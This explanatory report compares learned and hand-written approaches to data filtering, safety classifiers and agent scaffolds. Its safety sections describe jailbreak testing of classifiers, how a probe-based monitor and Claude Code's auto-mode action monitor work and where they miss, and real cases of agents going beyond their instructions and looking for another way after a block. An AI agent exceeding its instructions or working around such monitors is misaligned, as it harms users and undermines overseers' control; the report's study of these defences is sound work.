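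Reflection AI found new rules through a design search with human review instead of using Gopher's web rules, which in its tests would have removed 80–88% of the technical text in its final corpus. A program listed simple conditions, such as a limit on word length, and measured how much each one raised the average quality of the remaining text relative to the share of tokens it removed. People read the text that the top-scoring conditions would remove, chose one condition, sometimes adjusted it, and repeated the search.

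Reflection AI trained its own quality classifier for the later stage. Training with DCLM's classifier instead would have taken 1.35 times as much compute to reach the same loss on general web text.

### What people still decide

Each of these classifiers starts from someone's idea of quality. Hugging Face told Llama 3 to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. Reflection AI wrote its judge's instructions by hand and tested classifiers on hand-picked pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects, roughly the kind that C4's word list wrongly removed. DataRater needs no written definition of quality, but someone has to choose the held-out text. On a corpus that was over 97% English, it gave low ratings to text in other languages.

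People also set the thresholds. DataRater's developers tested five discard rates and chose 10%, 50% or 75%, depending on the corpus. Reflection AI divided its English pages into 20 quality tiers and found that the best cut-off moved from the top three tiers to the top six as its test models got larger. It kept the top nine tiers for the full-size model, a guess beyond the range of the experiment.

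Deduplication still uses a hand-designed algorithm. FineWeb's version computes 14 groups of eight short fingerprints for each page and treats two pages as duplicates if any group matches completely. Pages that share a fraction s of their five-word sequences match with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% when s is 0.75 and 5% when s is 0.5. Setting this up also takes experiments. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all snapshots together, and found that the 10% of an old snapshot that survived was worse training text than the 90% they had deleted.

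Developers also remove or change data for reasons that have little to do with quality. Hugging Face anonymized email and public IP addresses, and Reflection AI deleted code with restrictive licences. Developers may also delete pages that overlap with benchmark questions. Training a filter only to raise scores would not reward any of these changes.

### Do classifiers narrow the data?

Critics worry that classifiers reward a certain style or topic and improve models mainly on tests. There is good evidence that classifiers narrow the data. Compared with FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text about education and history and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on it was also worse at predicting tweets in African American English, so dropping the word list didn't by itself solve the problem Dodge and colleagues found. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data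 Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on DCLM's examples tended to mark news articles as low quality, apparently because they weren't written as questions and answers.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Depending on the classifier, about 5–7% of pages went from rejected to accepted. The labels are partly at fault, since human raters scored pages 0.77 points lower than the labelling model did. But that comparison used only the 100 pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

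The evidence on benchmarks is more mixed. Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag questions and retrained their model. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, so leaked questions probably don't explain DCLM's gains on those tests. But the selected text may still resemble the questions in subtler ways. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that pages selected by common classifiers lay closer to benchmark questions in a numerical representation of their content. Accuracy on one ARC test was highest when the classifier's examples of good text were that test's own questions.

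Their other main result is more favourable to classifiers. As filtering became stricter, models usually did better on the test but often got worse at predicting the "good" examples themselves. An ideal classifier ranks a page by the ratio of its probability among the good examples to its probability in the ordinary crawl. It can therefore do well by rejecting typical web junk, without finding pages that closely match the examples. Reflection AI's gain on general web text also suggests that better filtering improves more than exam performance. The narrowing still matters for anyone who needs topics or dialects that a classifier scores too low, and using several classifiers, as Nvidia did, only partly solves this.

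### Rating data filters on the eight predictors

| Predictor | Situation in late 2026 | Favours learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Small training runs rank filters well, but the tests may miss lost topics and dialects | Mostly |
| Path for credit | Usually one training run per filter; meta-gradients give a direct but costly signal | Partly |
| Data | Billions of pages, with cheap labels from language models | Yes |
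| Number of uses | Billions of pages per corpus, and many models per corpus | Yes |
| Gap at equal compute | Classifiers plus rules beat rules alone; no direct test of DataRater against a good classifier | Yes for classifiers, unclear for DataRater |
| Compensates for a model's weakness | Filtering helps models that learn inefficiently from messy text, but compute will stay limited | Partly |
| Outside dependence | Text in and text out, so developers can swap filters freely | Yes |
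| Tolerable failures | One misjudged page hardly matters, but a consistent bias is hard to notice | Mostly |

These ratings favour learned models for judging quality, where classifiers have already beaten hand-written rules. They are less informative about whether meta-gradients will replace classifiers trained on labels. The most useful new evidence would be a comparison of filters on the same raw crawl that counts the compute used to train each one and tests dialects and neglected topics as well as the usual benchmarks.

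## How did safety filters move from word lists to models that read a policy?

A safety filter checks text, images or actions and blocks those that break a rule. Websites used filters to moderate posts long before chatbots existed, and AI companies now use them to check users' requests and models' answers. Over about ten years, learned models took over much of the work of applying the rules, but people continued to write the rules.

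### From word lists to toxicity scores

The word list that removed many medical and legal pages from C4 is the oldest kind of filter. Software compares each message with a list of banned words or patterns and blocks any match. This needs almost no computation, anyone can add a word in seconds, and the matched word shows why a message was blocked. But a list ignores context, so it can block harmless text and miss a threat made entirely of ordinary words. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes pattern rules as brittle but still common on social media.

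Trained classifiers can consider a word in the context of its sentence. The best known is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. People labelled example comments, and a model learned from them to give new comments a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Perspective was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

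Perspective had problems with context too. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", and later research found that it flagged too much text in African American English, as C4's word list had. It also scored each comment without the surrounding conversation.

The rule for what counted as toxic became harder to find. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable comment that was also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but under its instructions to annotators, either condition was enough. Jigsaw also retrained the model without letting users choose a version, and there was no edited rule that outsiders could compare with the old one. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

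Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

### A list of harms in the prompt

Perspective's users had to accept Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, instead takes a list of harms as part of its input. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and self-harm. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model receives the categories, a conversation and an instruction to judge either the user or the AI. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any violated categories.

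During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to follow the list it received. In principle, a developer could then replace the six default categories with another list without retraining the model.

In practice, Llama Guard seems to keep relying on its training categories even when given a different policy. Majumdar and colleagues tested a later version, Llama Guard 4, on 1,000 posts by verified organisations on the social network Bluesky. Human annotators judged none of the posts harmful, but Llama Guard flagged about 15% of them using its own categories and 4.5% using Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was based on flagged 2% using Bluesky's policy. The test is somewhat harsh, since Meta built Llama Guard for conversations with AI, not social media. But *PolicyShiftGuard*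 (2026) reports a similar weakness in image filters, which often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy.

### Written rules that generate training data

Labelling examples by hand is slow, and real examples of the most dangerous requests are rare. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how to train a filter mostly on synthetic examples. People write a "constitution" that defines allowed and disallowed content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's model Claude then helps generate prompts and answers of each kind, including translations and variations in style, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. To change a rule, developers edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain.

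Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant difference. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

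Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter much cheaper by reusing computation from the model it protects. As that model generates an answer, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns them into an estimated probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top \psi + b)$$

Here ψ stands for the activations, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed ψ. It checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, which evaluates both the question and the answer. The system then combines the two scores.

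Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation. Testers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts to break the system, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the previous design.

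Most of the reduction in refusals didn't depend on the new architecture. Anthropic calls the new system's refusal rate an 87% improvement on the original 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues also measured a newer build of the old design, which refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's clearer gain was in efficiency, since it used 3.5% as much computation as that build.

### Why small false-alarm rates matter

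Harmful messages are usually rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a filter checks 1 million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and catches 950 of the harmful ones (95%). If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, it produces 9,990 false alarms, and only about 9% of its flags are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it produces about 500 false alarms, and about 66% of its flags are correct.

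In general, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the share of messages that are harmful, r is the share of harmful messages the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless messages it flags. If only 100 of the million messages were harmful, even the filter with 0.05% false alarms would be right only about 16% of the time.

Anthropic's 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on f, the false-alarm rate in this formula, because Cunningham and colleagues counted every flagged query, including any that were really harmful. It doesn't measure what share of the flags were right.

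The Bluesky study shows the same problem with real posts. Human annotators judged 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts harmful. Majumdar and colleagues gave four general-purpose models Bluesky's full policy, and between 31% and 55% of each model's flags were correct. The best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of the harmful posts, which implies that it flagged between 1% and 2% of the harmless ones. Bluesky's own system raised no false alarms in this sample but caught only 12% of the harmful posts. These percentages are rough because the sample contained fewer than 30 harmful posts.

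### Models that read the policy

Those four models worked from the policy in the prompt, without having been trained to enforce Bluesky's rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models built to work this way. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. OpenAI contrasts this with a traditional classifier, which never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

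The filter therefore learns to apply a policy, but it again takes text written by people as a direct input. People had been writing rules all along. The word list was itself the rule, Perspective's rules were in the instructions to annotators, and those for Constitutional Classifiers were in the text that guided the synthetic examples. Hartmann and colleagues point out that models accepting a policy let whoever writes the prompt choose the definition. They add that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

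The hand-written part can also be long. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and about 26,000 in Meta's. Models that received only the names and short descriptions of banned categories flagged far too many posts, and adding detailed rules roughly halved their flagging rates. But when the researchers asked Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to justify its decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, it cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules, though some of the others may not have applied to those posts.

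Models that read a policy don't always apply it correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, Safety Reasoner on 52.2% and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 on 43.2%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

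Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that such models should only assist human moderators, because a model cannot take responsibility for its decisions. That objection applies equally to older classifiers. A risk more specific to models that read a policy is that communities may start rewording their rules to suit the model, so that its limitations shape what the community can prohibit. Neumann and colleagues raise this risk but don't measure how often it happens.

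### Cost, delay, change and explanation

| Filter | Cost per message | Delay | How to change a rule | How to explain a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Almost nothing | Almost none | Edit the list | Point to the matched word |
| Perspective | Low, and free to users | About 0.1 seconds | Wait for Jigsaw to retrain it | A score without a reason |
| Llama Guard | One run of a language model | Short, since the verdict is a few tokens | Edit the categories, with uncertain results, or retrain | The name of a category |
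| Constitutional Classifiers (2026) | About 1% of the main model's computation | Little, since it runs as the model answers | Edit the rules, generate examples and retrain | A score, with the written rules as background |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | High | Long, since the model reasons first | Edit the policy | Written reasoning, which may be wrong |

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can misstate the policy it received. A moderator who uses that reasoning to answer a user's appeal could cite a rule that isn't in the policy.

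Developers still use older kinds of filter alongside newer ones because the newer ones cost more and take longer to run. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives cost and delay as reasons why developers built specialised moderation models instead of relying on general-purpose ones. OpenAI uses small classifiers to find content about subjects such as biology and self-harm, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. Sometimes the review happens after the user has received an answer, so that the user doesn't have to wait for it. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's launches.

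A long policy slows a filter only moderately. In the Bluesky tests, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with only the category descriptions. Filters can also save time by skipping written reasoning when it is unlikely to change the verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a filter that learns to predict this for each policy. The filter's test policies came from the same synthetic process as its training policies, so it may do worse on policies that companies use.

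### Claude Code's auto mode

Filters now check actions as well as text. Claude Code used to decide whether to run a command by applying fixed permission rules or asking the user. In auto mode, a second model makes many of these decisions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of checks. A fixed list first allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. Edits inside the project folder are also allowed. Most other actions go to the second model, whose prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. Users can edit these rules. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

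The second model first makes a quick decision on whether to block an action, and is biased towards blocking. If it decides to block, it evaluates the action again with written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the quick check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. The second check also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

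A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, because the agent learns why the action was blocked and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. The main evidence in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

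Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, which is at least consistent with inattention. The result shows that auto mode beats a typical distracted reviewer, but doesn't show that it beats a careful one. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

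Fixed permission rules still run before the second model, except for very broad ones that would let arbitrary code skip the check. Anthropic has also added "hard deny" rules for actions that the model should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Learned judgement has mainly replaced fixed rules in the cases between "always allow" and "never allow".

### Where exact matching persists

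Matching against a list is still standard for known images of child sexual abuse. Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each uploaded image and compares it with hashes of images that people have already reviewed. Some systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, base the hash on how the image looks, so a resized copy still matches.

A hash match points to a particular image that someone has already judged illegal, which is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score. Strong evidence matters because a false alarm can lead to an accusation of a serious crime. A service that checked a billion harmless images with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would wrongly flag 500,000 of them. Organisations can also share hashes without sharing the images, whereas training a classifier requires access to material that the law tightly restricts. US law also requires companies to report such images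 when they find them. But a hash list can't recognise a new image, so services also need classifiers and human reviewers.

### Rating safety filters on the eight predictors

| Predictor | Situation in late 2026 | Favours learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Labelled tests and attempted attacks are useful, but people disagree about borderline cases | Partly |
| Path for credit | Developers can compare each verdict directly with a label | Yes |
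| Data | Written rules can generate many examples, but real cases of serious harm are scarce | Mostly |
| Number of uses | Large services check millions of messages a day | Yes |
| Gap at equal compute | Policy-reading models beat Bluesky's system overall, but not in a compute-matched test; well-trained classifiers can still beat policy-reading models | Unclear |
| Compensates for a model's weakness | Filters catch requests that the main model should have refused, but a separate check remains useful | Partly |
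| Outside dependence | Most filters output a label or score, though a new filter may need new thresholds | Mostly |
| Tolerable failures | A blocked command costs a retry, but a missed weapons request or a false accusation can do serious harm | Depends on the use |

These ratings apply to enforcing a policy. Writing the policy rates much worse on the first predictor, because no dataset contains the correct answer to what a platform should allow. A design search could look for wording that makes a model agree more often with human moderators, but people would still have to decide which moderators' judgements to use as the target.

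## Are agent scaffolds being absorbed into models or designed by search?

Both are happening, mostly to different parts of the scaffold. Developers have deleted instructions and control code that their newer models no longer need, and automatic search has added tools, checks and notes that no person wrote. Neither process has removed the need for a scaffold. The evidence for automatic search is also weaker than a reader would expect from its headline scores.

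### What each part makes up for

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) connects the parts of a scaffold to the ways agents fail. The table follows its scheme and adds the control loop.

| Part | What it does | Weakness it makes up for |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Give the goal, the workflow and facts about the job | Missing knowledge, poor planning |
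| Skills | Hold instructions in files that the agent loads when needed | Trouble following long instructions |
| Tools | Give the model actions, sometimes combining several steps | Wrong or malformed actions |
| Context management | Trims, stores or summarizes old material | Losing track during long jobs |
| Middleware | Runs checks before or after a model's action | Ignoring rules, repeating failed steps |
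| Subagents | Handle part of a job in a separate context | Distraction by unrelated material |
| Control loop | Runs the model's commands and returns the results | None that training could fix |

The control loop is an exception because, however capable a model becomes, some other program has to run its commands.

In one of Yang and colleagues' test tasks, a model handles a company's equipment requests while keeping each department within budget. With a general-purpose scaffold, Google's large model Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 97.3% accuracy at $0.22 per request, while the small open model Gemma 4 reached 75.0%. An automatic search then gave the small model a detailed plan, a shorter list of tools and a check that stopped it from sending the same message twice. Its accuracy rose to 98.3%, at 8% of the large model's cost.

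### What newer models made unnecessary

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. Its clearest example is an agent Anthropic built for long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added resets that cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, so the resets became what Anthropic calls "dead weight", even though the model hadn't learned to perform them itself.

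Anthropic made a large cut to Claude Code's system prompt in July 2026 for several reasons. It found that a single request could contain conflicting instructions about comments and documentation from the system prompt, skills and user. Other text repeated how to use a tool, because earlier models sometimes missed instructions that appeared only once. Anthropic had also supplied examples of tool use, but found that these made its newest models explore fewer approaches. It now tries to make the tool itself clearer, for instance by listing "pending", "in progress" and "completed" as the only statuses for a to-do item.

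The announcement includes no evaluation scores, so "no measurable loss" could still mean a small loss. It also includes no results for older models with the short prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of the deleted text those models had needed and how much had never been useful.

Anthropic has also moved some orchestration, the choice of which steps to run and where their results go, from fixed code to code that the model writes. The standard loop adds every tool result to the context, so a model that needs one column of a large table has to process the whole table. Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 write and run code that calls tools and filters their results, so engineers don't have to write a filter for each case and only the final output reaches the model's context. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Anthropic doesn't say how much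 computation each version used, so the comparison may not be compute-matched.

This change took a decision away from the scaffold but required a new part, a place to run the code. Claude Code's scaffold has also gained many more tools, some of which stay out of the context until the agent searches for them. Anthropic advises people who build agents to spend a lot of time on the system prompt because it tells the model what product it is working in, which the model won't learn from training on general data.

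### How search designs a scaffold

Automatic scaffold search is design search applied to an agent. It runs the agent on a set of tasks, diagnoses the failures, edits the scaffold, tests the new version, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats.

Two systems from 2024 established the approach. ADAS had a language model write new agents as code. AFlow treated an agent's workflow as a graph of steps and used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries more variations on designs that have done well. These early searches relied mainly on final scores, which are expensive to collect and don't show why an agent failed. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of generating a single agent with ADAS at about $500, on a set of only 20 visual puzzles.

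Newer searches give the editing model much more evidence. Meta-Harness, from March 2026, lets it read the code, scores and logs of earlier attempts. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires the editing agent to predict, for every edit, which failure it should fix, which tasks it should improve and which tasks it might make worse. The system checks the prediction in the next round and undoes edits that didn't work.

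Lin and colleagues started with a scaffold whose only tool ran shell commands. They used GPT-5.4 both to do the tasks and to edit the scaffold. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's human-designed Codex scaffold scored 71.9%, only 2.2 points more than the starting scaffold.

Most of the improvement came from outside the system prompt. Lin and colleagues added each kind of change to the original scaffold separately. The new memory file raised the score to 75.3%, the tools to 73.0% and the middleware to 71.9%, while the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. This fits Anthropic's experience that general advice is the easiest part to delete. The memory file, by contrast, contained 12 specific lessons about cases that are easy to get wrong, and the shell tool had grown to 1,364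 lines.

The editing agent predicted 51% of the tasks that its edits would fix, but only 11% of those they would break. A search therefore has to test each edit on many tasks, and these tests use most of its compute. Ten rounds with at least two attempts at each of 89 tasks require at least 1,780 attempts.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of task attempts by testing each scaffold edit on a small batch first. Only edits that help there are tested on a separate development set. The system also records why earlier edits worked or failed, and can combine parts of several past scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.6, it raised scores by 9.0 points on GAIA2, which simulates a smartphone assistant, 9.6 on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and 10.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On GAIA2 it reached its best development score after about 1,000 task attempts.

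Park and colleagues also ran Meta-Harness, which used about 2,800 attempts on GAIA2 and scored 53.2% on the test tasks, compared with 53.0% for the default scaffold. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which uses tree search, beat Meta-Harness by 7.2 points on a customer-service benchmark and 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified when each method could test 15 candidates. Developers of competing methods ran both comparisons, so Meta-Harness may do better when its own developers run it.

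Published search budgets can also leave out some of the computation used. Following earlier work, *HarnessForge* (2026) counts task attempts but not the computation used by the model that writes the edits.

### What search fixed and what training absorbed

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested search and absorption on the same models in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*. Their main benchmark, DeepPlanning, asks an agent to plan a multi-day trip using tools for flights, hotels and attractions. A program scores the plan from 0 to 1 against fixed constraints. Tian and colleagues used 48 tasks for all searching and training and kept 72 others for the final tests. The main models were the small Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B.

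Any run that scored at least 0.5 counted as healthy. An automatic checker put every other run into the first of four failure classes that applied:

- **Unsupported claims:** nothing the agent had retrieved supported at least half of the plan's factual claims, or the agent finished with unresolved items.
- **Scaffold friction:** the scaffold itself got in the way, for example by blocking ten or more tool calls.
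- **Loops:** the agent made the same call at least three times, used 90% of its allowed steps or had its run cut off.
- **Poor plans:** none of the above applied. Usually the agent had delivered a plan, but a bad one.

In each round of the search, a larger model, Kimi K3, read a summary of the failures and proposed two edits. Tian and colleagues ran each version four times on the 48 tasks and kept the better edit if it passed fixed rules. They then measured the new scaffold again to guard against picking a version that was just lucky. In three late rounds, the winning versions first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again.

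On the held-out tasks, the search raised the 4B model's score from 0.16 to 0.30 and the 9B model's from 0.32 to 0.44. The next table gives the share of runs in each class on the 48 development tasks, before and after the search.

| Outcome | 4B before | 4B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 14.3% | 31.8% | 26.7% | 40.6% |
| Unsupported claims | 8.6% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 17.7% |
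| Scaffold friction | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Loops | 64.1% | 37.0% | 38.9% | 16.7% |
| Poor plans | 9.9% | 28.1% | 27.1% | 25.0% |

Loops became much rarer for both models, but poor plans did not. Poor plans nearly tripled for the 4B model, because many runs that would have got stuck now ended with one.

A simple identity shows why this limits the gain. An undelivered plan scores zero, so the average score S is the share of tasks with a delivered plan, r, times the average quality of those plans, q. On the development tasks, the 4B model went from

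$$0.59 \times 0.266 \approx 0.157 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.88 \times 0.332 \approx 0.292$$

and the gain splits into two terms:

$$\Delta S = q\,\Delta r + r'\,\Delta q = 0.266 \times 0.29 + 0.88 \times 0.066 \approx 0.077 + 0.058$$

where r′ is the delivery rate after the search. More than half of the gain came from delivering more plans. Had quality stayed at 0.266, even delivering every plan could not have raised the score above 0.266. At the new quality, delivering the remaining 12% would add only 0.04.

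The quality term also overstates how much the plans improved. On tasks where the 4B model delivered a plan both with the full scaffold and with no scaffold aids, the full scaffold raised average quality by only 0.011. The higher overall average seems to come mostly from a change in which tasks had a plan.

The "ceiling" in the title may partly be a limit of this search. Kimi K3 received a summary that didn't count which constraints the plans broke, so it had little evidence about why they were poor. Tian and colleagues tried supplying that information in a search with another model, Gemma 4 12B, and found no gain larger than the noise. That was one attempt, and a better search might still get further.

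They then collected the best runs under the improved scaffolds, 82 for the 4B model and 98 for the 9B model, and used them for fine-tuning. The method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. These are the held-out scores for the better of two LoRA variants at each size:

| Model | Original scaffold | Scaffold after search |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, not fine-tuned | 0.164 | 0.297 |
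| 4B, fine-tuned | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| 9B, not fine-tuned | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| 9B, fine-tuned | 0.454 | 0.449 |

The fine-tuned 9B model did as well with the original scaffold as with the improved one, so engineers could delete everything the search had added, which is absorption in the strict sense. Fine-tuning also reduced the 9B model's poor plans from 28% of held-out runs to 5%, while the search had barely reduced them. Fine-tuning improved the 4B model about as much as the search did, but the two together did better than either alone.

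To check whether any fine-tuning would have helped, Tian and colleagues trained the 9B model on the same inputs with the model's outputs shuffled among them. Its held-out score fell from 0.379 to 0.152, so the gain depended on what was in the successful runs. But even the original scaffold included a running record of facts, a check before the agent could finish and several hard blocks. The experiment therefore shows that a model can absorb a search's additions to a scaffold, but not that it could do without the rest of the scaffold.

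The result was different on WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks. The search raised the 9B model's score from 0.256 to 0.344 on 117 unseen tasks. On the development tasks, most of the gain came from a single edit that kept the last two full web pages in the context instead of one. Fine-tuning on successful runs produced no measurable gain. With the original scaffold, the fine-tuned versions scored 0.216 and 0.231, slightly below the model without fine-tuning, though the differences were within the noise.

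Tian and colleagues conclude that training can absorb changes to what a model writes, but not changes to what it sees. This makes sense, because fine-tuning can teach a model to stop repeating a search, but it can't give the model the contents of a page it no longer has. However, the evidence for this as a general rule is limited to two benchmarks and small models. A more capable agent might learn to reopen the page or write down what it needs, which would make changes to what it sees unnecessary.

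### Searched scaffolds against extra attempts

Search uses a lot of computation, and trying a task several times also raises scores. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared search with repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three models and a limit of five attempts per task. For the search, they used Lin and colleagues' method without the agent that looks up existing scaffolds for ideas.

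A single attempt with the starting scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks on average. Making five attempts and letting the model choose the best raised this to 72.3%, while five rounds of scaffold search gave 67.4%. Extra attempts also did better than search when both methods could use the benchmark's own tests. In that setting, however, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes, and real users seldom have a correct test for every task.

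This comparison leaves out a possible advantage of search. Attempting each task five times takes four extra runs on every future task, whereas the search for a scaffold is done only once. If a search took 1,780 runs and its scaffold helped as much as four extra runs per task, searching would require fewer total runs after 445 tasks. But this holds only if the scaffold helps on new tasks. When Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34, the average test score was 63.2% both before and after the search. A test on only 34 tasks could have missed a gain of a few points, but not one as large as those usually claimed.

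Lin and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They measured their 7.3-point gain on the same 89 tasks they used for the search. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search hadn't used, the scaffold raised the score by 0.4 points, or about two tasks in 500, though it used 12% fewer tokens. It raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but again on the original 89 tasks.

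The table collects results on tasks that the search didn't use.

| Search | Test tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| The same method, modified | 34 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| AutoSaddler | 300 from GAIA2 | 53.0% | 62.0% |
| AutoSaddler | 237 from SWE-Bench Pro | 37.3% | 46.9% |
| AutoSaddler | 40 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
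| Search with Qwen3.5-4B | 72 from DeepPlanning | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| Search with Qwen3.5-9B | 72 from DeepPlanning | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| Search with Qwen3.5-9B | 117 from WebArena-Lite | 0.256 | 0.344 |

Search can find improvements that carry over to new tasks, but not every search does. AutoSaddler's use of separate development tasks seems important. When Park and colleagues removed both that step and the review of past edits, the GAIA2 score fell to 50.6%, below the default scaffold. A second complete run of AutoSaddler on GAIA2 scored 58.6% instead of 62.0%, so results also vary by chance. Neither Park and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues compared their searches with extra attempts at equal cost.

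The default scaffolds that AutoSaddler improved may also have had obvious faults that an engineer could have fixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a scaffold that experts had tuned by hand scored 47.5% and AutoSaddler scored 50.0%, a difference of one task in 40. So there is better evidence that automatic search can match a good engineer than that it can beat one.

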